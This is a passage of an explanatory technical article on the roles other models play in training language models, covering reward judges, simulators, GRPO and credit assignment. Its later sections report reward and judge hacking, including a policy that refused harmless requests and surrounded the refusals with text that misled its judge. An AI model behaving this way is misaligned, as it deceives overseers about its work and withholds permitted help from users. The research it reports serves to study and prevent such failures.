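# The roles other models play in training a language model, and which of them teach it to deal with other AI systems

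## How a language model is trained, and where a second model can enter

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a network that can continue almost any document. Post-training then turns that network into an assistant that answers questions, uses tools and carries out tasks. In much of post-training, other models grade answers, comment on drafts, play the user, and sometimes compete or cooperate with the model being trained. How much this teaches the model about dealing with other AI systems depends on where the other models' output enters the training computation.

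### From text to answers

In pre-training, the network reads a stretch of text and predicts each next token. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next more probable. Because this is done for every token, a network trained on a transcript of two people haggling over a car learns to predict both the buyer and the seller. It does not learn to answer anyone. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a network fresh from pre-training is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

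Fine-tuning on examples fixes this. Developers collect prompts with good answers, add markers that show who wrote what, and continue with the same next-token prediction. They normally score only the network's predictions of the answer, so it learns to write answers rather than predict questions. In longer conversations, some developers train on every assistant reply and others only on the last, but neither group trains the network to predict the user's messages.

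Even at this stage, other models write much of the example data. Some recent recipes also train a set of specialist models, then use them all as teachers for one final model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kimi K3 had nine such teachers and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The learner imitates a teacher but never has to respond to it, so teachers receive little attention below.

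Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a score. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. The training program draws a prompt, and the policy writes until the task ends, perhaps calling tools or asking questions along the way. This complete run is called a *rollout*. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the rollout went. An update to the weights then makes the policy's choices in good rollouts more likely and its choices in bad ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. The reward may come from a program, such as a unit test or a check against a known answer, or from a learned judge of quality. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book about failed training runs, treats these as two separate kinds of work with separate problems.

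This stage used to take a small share of training compute. DeepSeek-R1, which made reinforcement learning on checkable answers popular, used 147,000 GPU-hours for this stage, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training the underlying model. The share has grown a good deal since.

### The objective and its gradient

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write a rollout as an alternating sequence

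$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_0$ is the prompt, $a_t$ is what the policy writes at turn $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is whatever comes back: a search result, an error message, a reply. With $\theta$ for the policy's weights and $R(\tau)$ for the reward, training tries to maximise the expected reward over rollouts,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

To improve $J$, the program needs to know how the probability of a rollout depends on the weights. Write $h_t$ for everything in the context when turn $t$ begins. The probability is then a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

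$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ then removes the first and last factors, because $\theta$ does not appear in them. Only the policy's own choices survive, and the result is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{policy's tokens}} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})\Big].$$

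Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the rollout. Moving the weights along the gradient of its log-probability makes that token more likely. The *advantage* $A_i$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

If another model replies to the policy, that model's behaviour is part of $P_{\text{env}}$. It affects which rollouts occur and their rewards, but the gradient calculation never differentiates through it. The gradient therefore carries no direct information about, for example, whether a softer opening would have drawn a better reply. Training can pick up this difference only if the policy tries both openings in different rollouts and receives different rewards.

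The derivation also assumes, as Ren and colleagues state, that the environment's dynamics do not depend on $\theta$. This holds for a database but not for a live copy of the policy acting as a conversation partner, because every update changes both sides of the conversation.

### Scoring answers against each other

The advantage needs a standard of comparison. Older methods train a second network, the value network, to predict the reward from each point in the text. (Reinforcement learning calls this network a "critic" too, but it outputs a number and never comments on anything.) Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The policy answers the same prompt several times, 64 times in the original experiments, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

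$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes every token of the first and last answers more likely and every token of the middle two less likely. The table compares this with two other outcomes.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Without the division |
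|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If only one of the four answers succeeds, training strongly reinforces it. If all four earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens mostly on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Some later variants drop the division, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers earn the same reward. Most implementations also cap how far one update can move the policy, and many add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model (one whose weights do not change).

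Only differences in reward within the group affect the update, so a judge that adds ten points to every answer changes nothing, but one that adds ten points only to long answers trains the policy to write longer ones. Chance differences between rollouts also affect the update. If a simulated customer happens to be patient in two rollouts and short-tempered in the other two, the rewards may be 1, 0, 0, 1 for that reason alone, and the update will still reinforce whatever the policy wrote to the patient customer. This averages out over many rollouts, but the variation slows learning.

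GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If one bad message causes a ten-turn task to fail, GRPO penalizes the nine sensible messages as much as the bad one. Deciding which agent, message or token earned the reward is called *credit assignment*. Ren and colleagues measured how a value network's estimates changed during 2,048 rollouts of a search agent, and found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation within a rollout. This result comes from a single training run, but it fits the intuition that an agent's chance of success changes mainly when it receives a response from outside.

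### The loss mask

A rollout with several turns contains both tokens the policy generated and tokens from other sources. The training program distinguishes them with a *loss mask*, a list with a one for each token the policy generated and a zero for every other token. Suppose a policy receives a 20-token request, generates a 10-token question, receives a 15-token reply from a simulated user and generates a 30-token answer. All 75 tokens stay in the context, but the gradient comes only from the 40 tokens in the question and the answer.

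*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, explains that without masking, the model would learn to reproduce the rows the database returned, and tokens it did not generate would corrupt the gradient. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds the practical reason that the gradient spikes in size when the environment produces unexpected text. Masking errors are easy to miss, and Verma devotes a chapter to one that silently ruins fine-tuning.

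Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what every speaker says next. From fine-tuning onwards, because of the mask, the policy gets no direct credit for predicting the other party's words, even if it will have to deal with others. It may still learn to predict them if doing so raises the reward.

### Five roles for a second model

A *second model* is any other model, or another copy of the policy, that takes part in this loop. There are four places for it. It can supply the reward, comment on a draft, produce the policy's next observation, or act in the task with a reward of its own. The last place gives two roles, depending on whose side the second model is on, so there are five in all:

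- A *judge* gives the output that becomes the reward, or a label for which of two answers is better.
- A *critic* comments in words on what the policy wrote.
- A *simulator* plays a user, a tool or a world, and so produces what the policy reads next.
- An *opponent* acts in the same task, and its reward falls when the policy's rises.
- A *partner* acts in the same task, and its interests coincide with the policy's, fully or partly.

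Training also uses the value network and the frozen reference copy, but only to help compute the update. Any of the five can be frozen or learn during training. When the second model is a current or earlier copy of the policy, the arrangement is called *self-play*.

### A fixed environment or another player

The equations above describe a single agent. They treat everything apart from the policy, including other models, as part of an environment with fixed rules. Littman called this view solipsistic in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) and proposed widening it to include other learning agents. A *Markov game* has a set of states and, for each agent $j$, a set of actions and a reward function $r^j$. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents. The second agent is a pure opponent if $r^2 = -r^1$ and a pure partner if $r^2 = r^1$. Most bargaining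 falls in between.

Several models can share a single objective. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) analyses language models that write successive parts of one answer. Their objective is the same expected reward as before, with the weights of all the models in place of $\theta$.

The single-agent description is not always a mistake. With two agents, the environment as the first one meets it is

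$$P^{1}(s' \mid s, a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \pi^2(a^2 \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2),$$

which averages over whatever the second agent might do. If the second agent's policy $\pi^2$ is frozen, $P^1$ is fixed as well, and the first agent has an ordinary single-agent problem, however clever the other model may be. Once $\pi^2$ learns, $P^1$ moves during training. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*.

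Rock, paper, scissors shows the effect, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Against an opponent that always plays rock, always playing paper earns +1 a round. If the opponent learns to play scissors instead, the same policy earns −1. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its behaviour stays the same, and the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

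Keeping the other player fixed avoids the moving target, but the learner may then do badly against other opponents. Littman trained a single-agent learner on a toy football game against an opponent that moved at random. It won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, 26.1% against a simple hand-written player, and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Training against a learning opponent did not solve the problem by itself. A second learner, trained against another of the same design, also lost every game to its own challenger. Both learners used a method that looks for one best move in each position, and in this game a good defender can block any predictable attack. Two learners that used an algorithm built for two players won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers.

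Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort the ways of coping with other learners into five levels, from ignoring them and treating their changes as noise to reasoning about what they believe and intend. If the second model also learns, GRPO in the form given above belongs at the lowest level, because nothing in its update represents another learner.

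This matters more as models interact more with other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, already treats agents that interact with each other as one of two main classes of use, alongside agents that assist people. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) points to new infrastructure for agents from different organisations to work together, and to an early accident in which many crawlers collecting training data jointly knocked small code-hosting sites offline. It also asserts that developers still train agents from a single-agent point of view. The paper uses this claim to motivate experiments with a multi-agent form of GRPO but does not survey what laboratories do, and the claim may be too sweeping. Judges, critics and simulators are common in training, and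 a policy that learns alongside them might pick up some skill in reading and answering another agent. Whether self-play, debate and AI feedback teach that skill or leave it largely untrained depends on what each role requires of the policy, which four conditions can test.

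## A test for whether a role trains interaction

A role gives the policy practice in dealing with another agent if it meets four conditions:

1. The policy reads the second model's words before it acts again.
2. Those words depend on what the policy did.
3. Using them well changes the reward.
4. The second model has information or aims of its own.

These conditions are a new way to compare the five roles, not an established test. Existing schemes sort models by their place in the training loop. Van Duijn and colleagues, for instance, name three places that a language model can fill in reinforcement learning: the policy, the transition function (the rule that produces the next state) and the reward function. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by whether they act on the rollouts or on the reward. Both schemes separate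 a judge from a simulator, but they don't separate a simulated search engine from a buyer with a secret price limit, since both produce what the policy reads next. Telling those two apart requires looking at how the second model's words affect the gradient.

### Where the second model's words enter

Let $b_t$ be the second model's output after the policy's turn $a_t$, and let $\sigma$ be the rule that gives its probabilities. Let $z$ stand for anything the second model knows or wants that the policy cannot see, such as a customer's budget. If the second model replies after every turn but the last, the probability of a rollout is

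$$p_\theta(\tau, z) = p(o_0, z)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\sigma(b_t \mid h_t, a_t, z),$$

and each reply joins the context for the next turn, so $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, b_t)$. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write a conversation between a simulated user and an assistant in this way, as alternating factors for the two models. Piche and colleagues do the same for a Markov game, with one factor per agent at every step.

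A judge adds no $\sigma$ factors, because the rollout ends before it responds and its output enters only through $R(\tau)$. A critic adds a $\sigma$ factor for its comment on the draft, but a policy factor conditioned on that comment, $\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid h_0, a_0, b_0)$, exists only if the policy then writes a revision. A simulator adds a $\sigma$ factor after every turn, and so does an opponent or a partner in a task with turns. Some joint tasks have no turns. If several workers write their parts in parallel and a program joins the parts, each worker adds a factor, but no later policy factor is conditioned on it.

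One model can fill two roles at once. The simulated users that Naous and colleagues trained write a private evaluation before each message, including a rating of the assistant from 1 to 5. The message is a $\sigma$ factor that the assistant reads. The rating can serve as the assistant's reward, which makes the simulator a judge as well. Using the rating this way cut the computation for a training run by more than half. The four conditions therefore apply to each output of a second model rather than to the model as a whole.

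In self-play, $\sigma$ also depends on $\theta$. *SimRec* (2026), a method for training a recommendation agent that can ask its users questions, allows the simulated user to be either a fixed outside model or the policy itself under a different prompt. In the second case, the gradient of $\log p_\theta$ has extra terms, $\nabla_\theta \log \sigma_\theta(b_t \mid h_t, a_t, z)$. A developer can mask them out, so that the policy learns only its own side of the conversation, or keep them and reward the other side as well.

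### What each condition does in the gradient

If the second model's words never appear in the policy's context, every term of the gradient has the form $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, where $h$ contains none of those words. If the policy were a table with one row for each possible context, training would never change the rows for contexts that contain the second model's words. But a neural network uses the same weights for every context, so training it in some contexts can also change its responses in others. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, rewarded a small network only on questions that came with a hint, and its answers to the same questions without a hint drifted substantially too. The reward did not depend on those answers, so nothing steered the drift towards better ones.

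A policy can learn to interact with another model even when the loss mask covers that model's replies, because the replies stay in the context. In *ReToolSQL*, the mask covers the rows a database returns, but training still shapes when and how the policy consults the database.

The next condition concerns the policy's influence on the reply. Write $V$ for the expected reward once a reply has arrived. The value of a message is

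$$Q(h_t, a_t) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid h_t, a_t)\, V(h_t, a_t, b),$$

where $\sigma$ now averages over $z$. A polite opening and a rude one can draw different replies only if $\sigma$ depends on $a_t$. If it does not, both openings meet the same replies, and no message can earn credit for drawing a better one. The policy may still learn to use what it reads, but it would learn that from a document as well.

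Then there is the reward. Suppose a simulated customer mentions a deadline, and the reward checks only whether the policy looked up the order before the customer spoke. Whatever the policy writes afterwards, the reward is the same number $R$, and the expected update for the next turn is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = R\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = R\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

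Shen and colleagues use this identity to show that a reward cannot, on average, reinforce actions that came after it. The identity also applies to a reply that the policy reads but has no reason to use.

The condition on information and aims matters because if a second model sees exactly what the policy sees, has no aims, and only talks, its messages are unrelated to whatever decides the reward. The best next action is then the same whatever the second model says, so training pushes the policy towards ignoring it. "Information" has to include the results of work that the policy has not done, since a stronger model can point out a mistake that the policy missed in material they both see.

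Aims matter even when no one has hidden information. Two chess players see the same board, but one player's move changes what the other should do, and predicting that move requires some idea of what the player is trying to achieve. A player who moves at random also changes the board, but practice against it carries over badly, as in Littman's football game. A model that has information but no aims meets the condition more weakly. If it always shares what it knows on request, it is much like a database to the policy, and practice with it is close to practice with a tool.

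### A question with two answers

An example shows what meeting the conditions does and does not achieve. The policy faces a question with two equally likely answers and cannot work out which is right, but the second model knows. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so guessing earns 0.5 on average. If the policy asks the second model, which replies falsely with probability $q$, following the reply earns $1-q$ on average.

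In a loop with only a judge, the policy picks an answer and the judge, which has the correct answer, scores it 1 or 0. Over many fresh questions, the updates for and against each answer cancel, and the policy stays at 0.5. The judge's information reaches the policy only as a number after the rollout ends. No rollout contains a reply, so training never shapes what the policy does with one.

Now let the policy ask. Say it follows the reply with probability $f$ and otherwise guesses. Its expected reward is

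$$J(f) = f(1-q) + (1-f)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{df} = \tfrac{1}{2} - q.$$

Training pushes $f$ up when $q$ is below one half and down when $q$ is above it. The upward push is strongest at $q = 0$. Suppose that in a GRPO group of four rollouts, two follow the reply and two guess, one correctly and one wrongly, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.58 for the two rollouts that followed and for the correct guess, and −1.73 for the wrong one. On average, training therefore makes guessing less likely and following more likely. Once every rollout follows the reply, all earn 1, the advantages are zero and learning stops.

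By then, the policy has learned to trust replies unconditionally. It has never received a false one, so no term of the gradient could make its trust depend on anything. If the same policy is later paired with a second model with $q = 0.8$, following the reply earns 0.2, while ignoring it would earn 0.5 and contradicting it would earn 0.8.

| What the policy does with the reply | $q = 0$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.8$ | Half the partners at 0, half at 0.8 |
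|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Contradicts it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follows or contradicts it, knowing $q$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The last column may be the most useful for designing such training. Adding liars to the mix is not enough if the policy cannot tell the partners apart. The average rate of false replies is 0.4, so the policy can then do no better than follow everyone, which scores 0.6. To reach 0.9, it needs something in its context that separates the partners, such as a record of earlier replies or a way to check one. Guo and colleagues give the ideal adjustment for a source of known reliability on questions with four options. With two options, the adjustment shifts the log-odds of the suggested answer by $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is zero at $q = 0.5$, about −1.39 at $q = 0.8$, and infinite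 at $q = 0$.

Something close to this has happened with a trained agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it learned to copy an expert bot that knew the order. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, although it could see its own past rewards and would have done better by doing nothing. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, had already reported that it followed wrong demonstrations. The paper called this unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

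Guo and colleagues rewarded a small network for following hints whether or not the source was informative, and the network came to trust an uninformative source as well. In the two-answer example, the model learns blind trust even though it is rewarded only for being right. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that language models do pass on false reports. Across fourteen models, a false claim in a subagent's summary reached the final answer in 40.1% of cases on average.

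All four conditions hold in the example at $q = 0$. They are necessary for practice, but how good the practice is depends on the range of partners the policy meets.

### By a model, on its text, or in exchange with it

People say of very different arrangements that one model "trained" another, and only some of them involve an exchange.

A model can train the policy by scoring it. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent together with the subagents that do research for it. A judge estimates how much each subagent's report contributed, and this determines how much credit the report gets. The judge is used only during training. Its estimates determine which behaviour becomes more likely, but the agents never have to reply to it.

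A model can also write the text on which the policy trains, which can change how the policy treats others, sometimes substantially. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had one model write sets of more than 12,000 documents about how people use AI. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but gave the users different motives. Copies of a second model, Qwen3-32B, each trained on one set and then played a trust game, in which the model can send up to $10 to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. When playing with a user of AI assistants who had a record of ten fair exchanges, the copies that had read about helpful users sent about $8.6, while those that had read about exploitative users sent $3.7. The copies exchanged no messages with anyone during this training, so the documents changed what they expected of others without giving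 them practice in finding out whether a particular player deserved their trust.

Recorded conversations are a harder case because they look like an exchange. A policy trained on the transcript of a negotiation between two other models reads replies and learns to continue from them. But those replies respond to the recorded messages, so they would be the same whatever the policy did.

All four conditions can hold only when the second model generates its reply during the rollout, after the policy's own words. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines such an exchange with a quite different kind of training. Its agent converses with a frozen simulated user, whose next message answers what the agent has just written. A coach model also reads the simulated user's private thoughts and turns them into short notes on what the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent that sees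 the notes then re-scores the tokens the agent has already written, and training moves the agent towards those scores. The notes steer the agent's training in detail, but they give it no practice in taking advice because it never reads them while it acts.

### Labels, and partners that learn

Two further questions matter for how well practice prepares a model to deal with other AI systems. They are not conditions of the test, because a role can meet all four conditions whatever the answers are.

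The policy may behave differently when it is told that the other party is an AI, because that label is part of its context $h_t$. A simulated user is an AI system that the context presents as a person. The policy can still learn to ask, check and haggle with it, since the gradient depends on the replies and not on who produced them. But if the policy has practised only with partners labelled as people, its habits may or may not carry over to one labelled as an AI agent. In the trust game, the two kinds of reading had a smaller effect on what models sent to an unfamiliar AI agent than to an unfamiliar person.

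A second model can meet every condition without learning itself, as the frozen simulated user in *MIMESIS* does. A judge that keeps learning during the run meets no more of the conditions than a frozen one, because the policy still never reads its output. Whether the partner learns does matter, though, because the policy's habits may stop working when the partner changes. Some developers use frozen and learning partners in turn. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 with frozen subagents before training both together. *From Delegation to Coordination* gives a practical reason to train the main agent and subagents together when they share weights: otherwise the main agent practises with the old subagents and then has to work with new ones.

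### The five roles against the conditions

The table applies the conditions to each role as defined. Its answers are provisional, and "depends" means the answer varies with the developer's design.

| Role | The policy reads the words before acting again | The words depend on what the policy did | Using them well changes the reward | Information or aims of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | No | Yes | No, since the policy has nothing to use | Depends: yes with a reference answer or test results |
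| Critic | Depends: yes if the policy revises its draft | Yes | Depends: yes if the reward is for the revision | Depends: yes if it sees or works out what the policy missed |
| Simulator | Yes | Yes | Depends: yes if the task cannot succeed without the replies | Depends: yes with a hidden need, budget or mood |
| Opponent | Depends: yes in a game with turns | Depends: yes if it sees the policy's moves | Depends: yes if the policy can still respond | Yes, opposed aims |
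| Partner | Depends: no if all work in parallel | Depends: yes if the policy briefs or answers it | Depends: yes if the policy builds on its work | Depends: often information, sometimes aims |

Only the judge fails the test by definition. If a developer shows the policy a judge's explanation and lets it try again, the judge is also acting as a critic, and the critic's row applies. The simulator comes closest to passing by definition, but a simulated user who states everything in the opening message leaves the policy little to find out. Opponents always have aims of their own, though not every game gives the policy a chance to respond to them. The answers vary most for partners. A subagent that searches documents and reports back has information that the orchestrator lacks, but it usually has the same goal, and practice with it may be much like the two-answer example with $q$ close to zero.

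### Skill without practice

A model may learn to interact without this kind of training. Pre-training data includes a vast number of arguments, negotiations and lies between people, and a model that reasons well may work out how far to rely on someone.

There is good evidence for the second route. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. In each, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or take the work over, and the optimal choice was the one with the lowest expected cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5%, and all six often paid for checks that were not worth the cost. The prompts spelled out how each partner behaves and what each choice costs, so the models had the equivalent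 of $q$, which strangers seldom supply. Still, Sol's score is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must practise with others before it can rely on them sensibly.

The objection is fair, and the four conditions do not answer it, because they test what training exercises, not what a model can do. A model may have learned the skill elsewhere despite a "no" in the table, and may lack it despite a row of "yes". Chu and Huang's scores do not show where GPT-5.6 Sol got its ability either, since they describe only finished models. Finding out what a role contributed would require testing the same model before and after training with it, which outsiders can rarely do. Guo and colleagues turned to a small network of their own because they lacked the intermediate versions of the language models they had tested.

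## The judge: a model that supplies the reward

No program can check an essay or a piece of advice the way a unit test checks code, and even a mathematical answer can take many equivalent forms. Developers use a judge to supply the reward for such tasks.

### Three ways to score an answer

The oldest kind of judge is a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single number. Developers fit it to comparisons. For a prompt $s$, a person or another model picks the better of two answers. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

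$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(s,a_w) - R(s,a_l)\big)\big],$$

where $a_w$ is the answer the labeller picked and $a_l$ is the other one. Suppose the reward model scores the picked answer one point below its rival. It then gives the labeller's choice a probability of only 27%, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the first score up and the second down. Because only differences matter, the scores have no natural zero, but GRPO does not need one.

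A *prompted judge* is a general language model that receives instructions, the question, the policy's answer and sometimes a reference answer. Its reply has to be converted into a numerical reward. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks the judge whether the final answer is correct and computes the reward from how much more probable "Yes" is than "No". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ask for a whole number from 0 to 9 and average the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 therefore gives a reward of 7.4. The decimals help to avoid ties, and a group of tied answers gives GRPO no training signal. Liu and colleagues also tried a judge that compares answers two at a time, and rewarded each answer by the share of its group that it beat. A group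 of eight answers contains 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long.

A *reasoning judge* writes out an analysis before it scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the most thorough one wrote 982 tokens on average, and the reasoning judges used as many GPUs as training the policy did.

The labels first came from people. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI applied the method to summaries in 2020 and to a general assistant, InstructGPT, in 2022. Even with human labels, a model scored the rollouts, because the policy produced too many during training to pay people to judge them all. AI feedback then replaced the people who labelled the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which also has the model criticise its own drafts, made this well known in 2022, and reasoning judges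 followed a few years later. Little changed for the policy, which received a number in every case.

### What reaches the policy

The judge does not meet all four conditions because the policy never reads its output. A reasoning judge may generate 982 tokens explaining where an answer goes wrong, but the training program keeps only the score. The policy therefore gets no practice in responding to objections, requesting clarification, or recognizing that it has lost the judge's trust.

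The score still shapes the policy a great deal. Write the reward for answer $i$ as $r_i = q_i + e_i$, where $q_i$ is the true quality and $e_i$ is the judge's error. The update uses only the sum, so a turn of phrase that adds half a point of error gets the same reinforcement as a real improvement worth half a point. As the policy produces more of whatever scores well, judge errors that were rare on its early answers become common. Raising the score this way, without doing the task better, is called *judge hacking*.

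Giving the judge a reference answer does not always stop a policy from exploiting it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with half a billion parameters on school mathematics, using a judge three times its size that had the correct answers. The policy learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed at the same time as the size of the gradient jumped. The paper argues that hacks often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the answer would lose the reward, and that penalising large gradients steers training away from them. The penalty worked in this run. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is made of discrete tokens, and it does not rule out wrong answers that keep their reward under small changes.

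### Reasoning judges and misleading answers

The best evidence on how a judge's quality affects the policy comes from Liu and colleagues, who designed their experiment so that they could measure the judge's errors. They used a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" to score answers to a broad mix of user requests. They then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 examples. Some judges learned to output the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold standard's. Each judge supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results on 1,000 new requests.

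Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason ended up hacking it. Most reached the judge's maximum score of 9, while their score from the gold standard rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it.

The policies trained with reasoning judges did well with the gold standard too. Their scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's answers and found that it had earned its high scores by refusing harmless requests and surrounding the refusal with text that misled the judge about what the rules allowed and how good the answer was. It did this consistently across the 100 answers they inspected. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times, in part to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to catch it.

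The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 judged answers on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, by comparing each with a baseline model's answer. On creative writing, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the same policy scored only 39.1%, but one trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs reached 86.2%, close to o3's score. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the judge. Since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, the result is weaker evidence about judges from other developers.

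How well a judge agreed with the gold standard beforehand was a poor guide to what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell: hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold standard's marking criteria | 89.7 | Fell: hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell: hacking |
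| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell: hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point of agreement but had opposite effects. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8B judge that wrote 43 tokens on average led to worse hacking than one that wrote 200, and neither did as well as the one that wrote 982. A likely explanation is that distillation passes on the gold standard's errors along with its standards. The other judges make different errors, which a policy can exploit without scoring well with gpt-oss-120b. A judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning makes much the same errors as gpt-oss-120b, so an answer that exploits them gets a high score from both. If so, "high" in the last column is not evidence of better answers, and a developer who used the gold standard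 to check the training would have seen nothing wrong.

### How fast hacking sets in, and where

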